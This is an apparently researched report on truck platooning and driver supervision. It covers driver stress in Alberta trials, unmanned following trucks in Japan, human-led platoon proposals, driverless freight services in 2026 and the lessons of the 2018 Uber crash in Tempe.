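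The engineers suggest that the longer gap led to more disengagements because more cars cut in. But cut-ins cannot have caused most of the disengagements, because analysts found only 52 cut-ins in the usable video from the whole trial. The following truck had 56 logged disengagements on two days with very little platooning. A steering mismatch caused 12 of them, poor lane markings caused two, and the other 42 have no recorded cause.

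### How an unreliable system adds to the driver's stress

The interviews and the researchers' observations show how one problem could lead to another, but not how common each problem was. When a car cut in closely, the following truck sometimes braked hard. The gap then opened, and the truck sped up to close it when the car left. The drivers called this a "yo-yo" effect.

To switch the automation back on, drivers had to look around the steering wheel to find the button. They worried that the haulier's monitoring system would record this as distraction and count it against them. The audible confirmation came late after they pressed the button, so for a moment they did not know whether the truck was driving itself. Changing the set speed also produced no immediate response.

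Each of these problems meant that drivers had to work out what their own truck was doing as well as watch the traffic. Even when the system was working normally, it kept moving the steering wheel to stay in the centre of the lane, which could draw the driver's attention. It also braked where a driver would have just taken a foot off the accelerator, and drivers worried that the frequent brake lights would confuse the traffic behind.

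The vehicle data partly support the complaints about braking. While platooning, the following truck slowed at 0.5 m/s² or more 147 times, compared with 71 times for the lead truck. Its deceleration reached 1.5 m/s² on 13 occasions, about once every 2.7 hours of platooning. The hardest braking was 2.02 m/s², after another vehicle suddenly cut in.

That is only a third of the 6 m/s² used in the emergency calculations for short gaps, so surprise may have bothered drivers more than the braking force. The counts also cover only the time in platoon mode, so they may miss harsh braking just after the platoon disengaged or during the early tests.

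Some of the drivers' stress came more from the job than from the automation. Drivers disliked the cameras pointed at them and worried about how others would judge their driving. They were paid by the kilometre, so they lost money whenever they had to wait for the other truck to be loaded, unloaded or repaired. The lead truck also drove at 95 km/h so that the following truck could catch up after a cut-in. Over 234 km, this takes 20 minutes longer than at the 110 km/h limit. One of the German drivers also complained about having to wait for his partner.

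The youngest and least experienced Alberta driver rated his stress at 9.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.5 for the others, and gave the system the lowest possible score for usefulness and satisfaction. His first platooning trip was on a road partly covered with snow. Another driver hardly used the automation on his first day, perhaps because he noticed that the steering pulled to the right. Both used it more on later trips, but the first driver's ratings of the system stayed low.

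Between their first and last trips, drivers became more familiar with the system (p = 0.052) but felt less able to understand and predict it (p = 0.089). Neither change is statistically significant, and the researchers compared only a handful of drivers on many measures. Still, the drop in perceived understanding is the opposite of what happened in Germany, where experience made drivers more confident. More practice may not reassure drivers if it mainly shows them new problems with the system. Software updates fixed only a minority of the problems, and the drivers' opinions did not improve.

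The evidence for stress comes almost entirely from what drivers said. The researchers examined eye and brain recordings around 15 cut-ins and several episodes of hard braking, but saw no change. Drivers may still have been stressed, because the researchers inspected 15-minute graphs by eye, on which a reaction lasting a few seconds would be easy to miss, and did not measure heart rate or skin conductance.

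### Long gaps and a clearer view

Even at the shortest setting, the Canadian trucks were about seven times as far apart as the German trucks. The association's public summary, *Cooperative Truck Platooning System (CTPS)*, nevertheless describes the Canadian trucks as travelling "in close formation". The next table uses the same trailer width and eye position as the earlier calculations.

| | Germany | Alberta, 3 s setting |
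|---|---|---|
| Actual gap | 15 m | about 106 m |
| Time gap at the usual speed | 0.68 s | about 4 s |
| Apparent width of the trailer | 9 degrees | 1.4 degrees |
| Hidden width 200 m from the driver's eye | 31 m | 5 m |

The Alberta drivers were stressed because the truck behaved unpredictably, the controls were awkward and the trial disrupted their work. A forward-view display would have solved none of these problems. The drivers could see most of the road and had several seconds to react, so neither a blocked view nor a very short gap can explain their complaints. The trial therefore cannot show whether such a display would help someone 15 m behind a trailer.

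The same faults would matter far more at a short gap. The Alberta trucks exchanged data over a mobile network, and average delays per trip ranged from 0.45 to 2.1 s. At a time gap of 0.68 s, a message delayed by even 0.7 s would arrive too late to prevent a collision if the lead truck braked hard. A driver who had to wait for a sound to confirm that the automation was working would have even less time.

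Other vehicles cut in more often when the gap was longer. Jiang and Shahbakhti (2023), in *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season*, report 1.6 cut-ins per hour at the 3 s setting and 5 per hour at 5 s. The German drivers had also noticed that cars were more likely to enter a larger gap, particularly near motorway junctions. Lengthening the gap to give the driver a better view may therefore expose the driver to more interruptions.

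The long gaps let the following driver see the road, but they also seem to have removed the fuel saving, so the haulier gained little from keeping the trucks together. On flat road, the following truck used 5.8 per cent less fuel than the lead truck. But the lead truck had used 8.3 per cent more than the other when they drove separately, so platooning did not widen the difference. On hilly road, the following truck used 10.7 per cent more fuel than the lead truck.

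## Taking the driver out of the following truck

Designers can keep the trucks close together and automate the following truck so that nobody has to supervise it, instead of lengthening the gap as in Alberta. It then no longer matters that the trailer ahead blocks the view from the cab. But the automation or the lead truck's driver still has to deal with every hazard on the road.

### Unmanned following trucks on a Japanese expressway

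Japan's transport and industry ministries tried this on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, hoping to relieve a shortage of truck drivers. The plan was to run platoons without drivers in the following trucks in 2020 and start commercial service as early as 2022, according to the transport ministry's notice *高速道路における後続車無人システム(後続車有人状態)を用いたトラックの隊列走行の公道実証を開始します* (MLIT, 2019).

The ministries began with a driver in every truck. They later extended the trials to tunnels and night driving (MLIT, *高速道路におけるトラック隊列走行の公道実証を実施します*, 2019). In February 2021, they ran the following trucks with no one in the driver's seat (MLIT, *高速道路におけるトラックの後続車無人隊列走行技術を実現しました*, 2021).

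| Trial | Speed | Gap | People in the following trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2019 | 70 km/h | about 10 m | Drivers with test-track experience |
| June 2019–February 2020 | 70–80 km/h | about 10 or 20 m | Drivers |
| 22 February 2021 | 80 km/h | about 9 m | Safety staff in the passenger seats |

The 2021 run covered about 15 km, or 11 minutes at 80 km/h. The three trucks were 0.4 s apart, too close for anyone aboard to prevent a collision by braking. The safety staff could at best have dealt with faults that developed slowly. The technology worked on this short trip, but 11 minutes is far too little driving to show how often it would fail in daily service.

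The same programme developed platoons with a driver in each following truck, and these used much longer gaps. Toyota Tsusho's *令和2年度「高度な自動走行・MaaS等の社会実装に向けた研究開発・実証事業」* (2021), the trading company's final report to the government, gives their time gap as 1.6 s, or 36 m at 80 km/h. When engineers shortened it to 1.0 s in 2018, the trucks drifted closer together than intended. On a test track in January 2021, a car in front of four such trucks slowed from 75 to 50 km/h at about 0.3 g, and the truck drivers stepped in and braked safely. ENSEMBLE likewise allowed short gaps only where the following truck needed no driver.

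Commercial service did not begin in 2022. The government turned to trucks that drive themselves individually, and UD Trucks (2024) describes tests aimed at expressway use from fiscal 2026. The communications ministry's *Start of Demonstrations for Self-driving Trucks on the New Tomei Expressway* (MIC, 2025) reports that in March 2025 part of the Shin-Tomei gained a priority lane for self-driving trucks between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. But EVMagz reports that a trial of a single semi-trailer in February and March 2026 used Level 2 automation, so the truck still needed a driver to supervise it five years after the run with empty driver's seats.

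### The work that moves to the lead driver

Without drivers in the following trucks, one person is responsible for the whole platoon. If each truck is 12 m long, three trucks with 9 m gaps form a column 54 m long. To change lanes, the lead driver has to find room for all of it and make sure no car is alongside the last truck.

The lead driver also takes on checks that a following driver could make from the cab. Someone in the following truck might notice that it is wandering in its lane, has locked on to the wrong vehicle or has a damaged tyre. If the cab is empty, sensors have to detect these problems, and the lead driver may have to decide what to do about them. The lead driver's mistakes also affect more vehicles. If the lead truck drifts onto the hard shoulder, the trucks behind may follow it, with nobody aboard to intervene.

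In *A Physiological Evaluation of Driver Workload in the Lead Vehicle* (2025), researchers from three Japanese universities used data from the Shin-Tomei trials to look for signs of driver strain. The participants were three professional truck drivers, all men, with an average age of 38. A chest sensor recorded their heartbeat, body movement and skin temperature. The platoon's three trucks drove 9 m apart at 80 km/h.

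On each of three days, each man spent one session of 30 to 40 minutes in the lead truck and the other two in a following truck as a precaution. After each session he drove back to the parking area alone, and the researchers compared these return drives with the drives in the lead truck.

Skin temperature was higher in the lead truck (p < 0.001). Neither heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, nor body movement differed significantly. The researchers interpret the warmer skin as a sign of higher workload.

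This is weak evidence that leading is stressful. The researchers acknowledge that acute stress usually narrows the blood vessels and cools the skin, but they argue that prolonged concentration can warm it. They did not account for the surrounding temperature, which could also have warmed the skin. The men led in a different order each day, but the solo drive always came after the platoon drive, so time of day or tiredness could explain part of the difference. With only three drivers, such a low p-value requires either a very consistent rise or an analysis that treats repeated readings from one driver as independent.

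The paper also contradicts itself about whether the lead driver was driving. It describes him in one place as driving by hand and in another as present only as a precaution while the automation drove. If the automation was driving, the experiment compared supervising with driving, and the result does not apply to someone who has to drive the lead truck.

*Design of Human-Machine Interface for Truck Platooning Using Driving Simulator* (Sugimachi, 2025) tested displays meant to help the lead driver see along the platoon. Camera images replaced the driver's mirrors, and a bird's-eye view showed where the other trucks were. Drivers changed lanes effectively with these displays, and the bird's-eye view significantly improved their acceptance of the system. Greater acceptance does not establish that drivers were less likely to pull out in front of a car.

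On the road, such a display could take the lead driver's eyes off the traffic even more than the screen in the German trial did, because two driverless trucks need more checking than one with a driver in it.

### Human-led platoons as a step towards driverless freight

In *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping this one driver is worthwhile. They see a platoon of automated trucks following a professional driver as a stage between today's driver assistance and fully driverless freight.

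They start with 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026, collected from official investigations and news reports. They attribute 31 of them (58.5 per cent) mainly to the truck driver and 13 (24.5 per cent) to other road users. Mechanical failure and bad weather each account for less than a tenth. Fatigue, speeding and inattention are recurring problems among the truck drivers, and automation does not get tired or distracted.

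Automation has other weaknesses, however. Snow hides lane markings and interferes with laser scanners, and black ice can look like dry road. On remote roads, maps may be out of date, the mobile signal may be poor and help may be far away. A driverless truck that cannot cope will usually pull over and stop, but a truck stopped on the shoulder is a hazard. Lu and colleagues conclude that an experienced driver in the lead truck could handle these situations for the whole platoon, while the trucks behind control their own speed and spacing.

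The following trucks would carry the sensors and software needed to drive alone, and engineers would develop and test these in the simpler setting of a platoon. As the software improved, the trucks could begin to travel without a leader. Lu and colleagues add that a visible driver in front would reassure the public and might reduce opposition from drivers' unions.

The crash figures support only part of this. Major crashes that attract investigators or reporters are not a representative sample, and a count of causes does not show how a platoon would have performed. The figures also give reason to worry about the lead driver. In one of the 53 cases, on Interstate 65 in Alabama in June 2021, a truck driver failed to react to a stationary queue. At the head of a platoon, the same lapse could bring two more trucks into the crash unless their automation detected the queue independently.

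That would be difficult at short gaps because the trailer blocks the following truck's cameras as well as a driver's view. The blocked view also weakens the plan to prepare the trucks for driving alone. Software running 9 m behind a trailer gets practice in following, lane-keeping and handling cars that cut in, but little in recognising a distant queue. A longer gap would let the truck see more of the road and learn more from it, but would save less fuel.

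The argument is more persuasive for remote and winter roads. A lead driver who feels the truck slip can slow the platoon, or stop and walk back to deal with a flat tyre. But short gaps may be unsafe on ice, and snow thrown up by the lead truck could cover the following truck's sensors. Lu and colleagues present a rationale but no experiment, so these points remain untested.

### Who was still aboard driverless trucks in late 2026

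Meanwhile, automated trucks that have no human-driven truck to follow have also advanced. Aurora, an American company, started a driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Peloton Technology, whose platoons kept a driver in the following truck, had closed in 2021.

"Driverless" has not always meant an empty cab. Aurora's trucks carried an observer as a safeguard until the company launched its second generation in July 2026, according to *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The new trucks can run without one. Whether anyone rides in the trucks of Kodiak, a competitor, depends on the route, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). A third service began in October with a truck by Volvo and software by Waabi, a Canadian company, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi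 Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026).

| Service | Person aboard | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Kodiak, Permian Basin oilfields | Nobody, since December 2024 | September 2026 |
| Kodiak, Dallas–Houston | Safety observer, whom Kodiak planned to remove by the end of 2026 | September 2026 |
| Aurora, second-generation trucks | Nobody required | July 2026 |
| Aurora, trucks made by PACCAR and Volvo | Makers still reviewing whether to allow trips without an observer | July 2026 |
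| Volvo and Waabi, Dallas–Houston | Observer in the driver's seat | October 2026 |

Companies are planning for far larger fleets. Aurora intends to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). Its production partner aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Paxton (2026) reports in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that the haulier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system.

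The safety record is still short. Aurora's system had covered about 440,000 driverless miles (710,000 km) by the end of June 2026. Large trucks in the United States are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so even an average fleet would most likely have no fatal crashes over that distance. Kodiak has driven more than 3.5 million autonomous miles between Dallas and Houston since 2019, but with safety drivers who could correct mistakes. By its own assessment, 93 per cent of the claims and evidence in Kodiak's safety case for long-haul routes were materially complete by the end of August.

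Aurora's ten driverless routes are also easier than those that concern Lu and colleagues, because they are in the American Sunbelt, where snow is rare. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. The progress of single trucks therefore weakens the case for a human leader more on southern motorways than on roads in northern Canada.

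Trucks that can drive alone also weaken the economic case for human-led platoons. A three-truck platoon with one driver saves two drivers, while three trucks that drive alone save all three and do not have to wait for one another. If a following truck could drive alone, saving fuel would be the main remaining reason to keep it in a platoon.

### How supervision failed in Tempe

A safety driver in an autonomous truck, much like a supervising driver in a platoon, watches automation that usually works and has to act when it does not. The best-documented failure of such supervision involved a car.

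On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact. The software tracked her but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to apply emergency braking once it could no longer avoid a collision, and relied on the operator to act.

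The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about 1 s before the impact and began to steer 0.02 s before it. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car detected Herzberg from about 112 m away, and hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 29 m. If Herzberg was visible to the operator by then, the operator had about 4 s to start braking.

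The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's management. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one months earlier. Its managers could review recordings from the camera inside the car but rarely did. The company also lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

Uber relied on the operator as the last defence against a fatal error, although the company hardly monitored operators and they rarely had to intervene. The crash is only one case, and an operator who looks at a phone is breaking the rules as well as losing concentration. But supervision also fails without a phone, as it did when the three Munich drivers waited for the car to prompt them to take over.

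### What the guidance now recommends

After the crash, the industry published guidance on how companies should choose and oversee these operators. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019) covers selection, initial and continuing training, and procedures before, during and after each trip. Under it, companies should also prepare operators for incidents and update the training as the technology changes.

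Virginia Tech built on this practice in its guidance for trucking fleets, *Trucking Fleet Concept of Operations for Automated Driving System-equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles*, which the US Department of Transportation funded. The guidance makes monitoring part of running an automated truck, along with inspections, maintenance and insurance. A fleet that follows it has to tell its safety operators to stay alert and also check whether they do.

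Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has proposed a more detailed system for managing fatigue among its test operators. It includes education, reporting, vigilance checks during the drive, extra tasks to keep operators engaged, and schedules adapted to reduce fatigue. Heikoop's experiments with red cars and letters suggest that the choice of task would matter in a truck.

A platoon could adopt much of this, but a camera that checks where the driver is looking would be less informative there. A driver who looks steadily through the windscreen of a single truck is at least facing the traffic, but one following a trailer could pass the same check while seeing almost none of the road ahead.

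The evidence for trucks is still incomplete. FMCSA (2025), the US truck safety regulator, describes a study in which Virginia Tech will measure workload, fatigue, alertness and distraction in drivers in the cabs of automated trucks and in remote operators who actively monitor them. The study will also examine how drivers take back control from the automation or a remote operator. The results may inform requests for exemptions from limits on drivers' working hours.

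A person may still supervise a truck with an empty cab remotely from an office. That person could become as bored as one in the cab, and would depend on a video link. Waabi rejects remote driving because of the delay, according to Lu and colleagues. Its remote staff give the truck general instructions, and the truck makes urgent decisions by itself.

### A clear view and more time

Safety drivers and platoon drivers are not fully comparable, and most of the differences make the platoon driver's job look harder. A safety driver in a single truck can see a queue, a closed lane or a broken-down car ahead. The driver can also check the automation against the scene, for example by noticing that the truck has not begun to slow for traffic. A platoon driver behind a trailer often has nothing to check the automation against until the lead truck brakes.

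The safety driver usually has more time too. Suppose a single truck that can brake at 5 m/s² is travelling at 105 km/h when a stationary vehicle comes into view 200 m ahead. The truck needs 85 m to stop, so the driver has almost 4 s to notice that the automation has missed the vehicle and start braking. That is longer than the average takeover time of 2.7 s, although slow or distracted drivers would still fail to stop in time. A platoon driver following at a time gap of 0.6 s has only about that long to react.

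Safety drivers also have specialist training, and their main job is to find faults in a system under development. A haulage driver might supervise a mature product every working day for years, with fewer failures to keep them alert and perhaps less support from their employer.

The Tempe operator could see the road ahead, a view that a forward-view display would try to restore to a platoon driver. She also had about seven times as long to react as a 0.6 s gap allows. She did not use either advantage because she was not watching the road.
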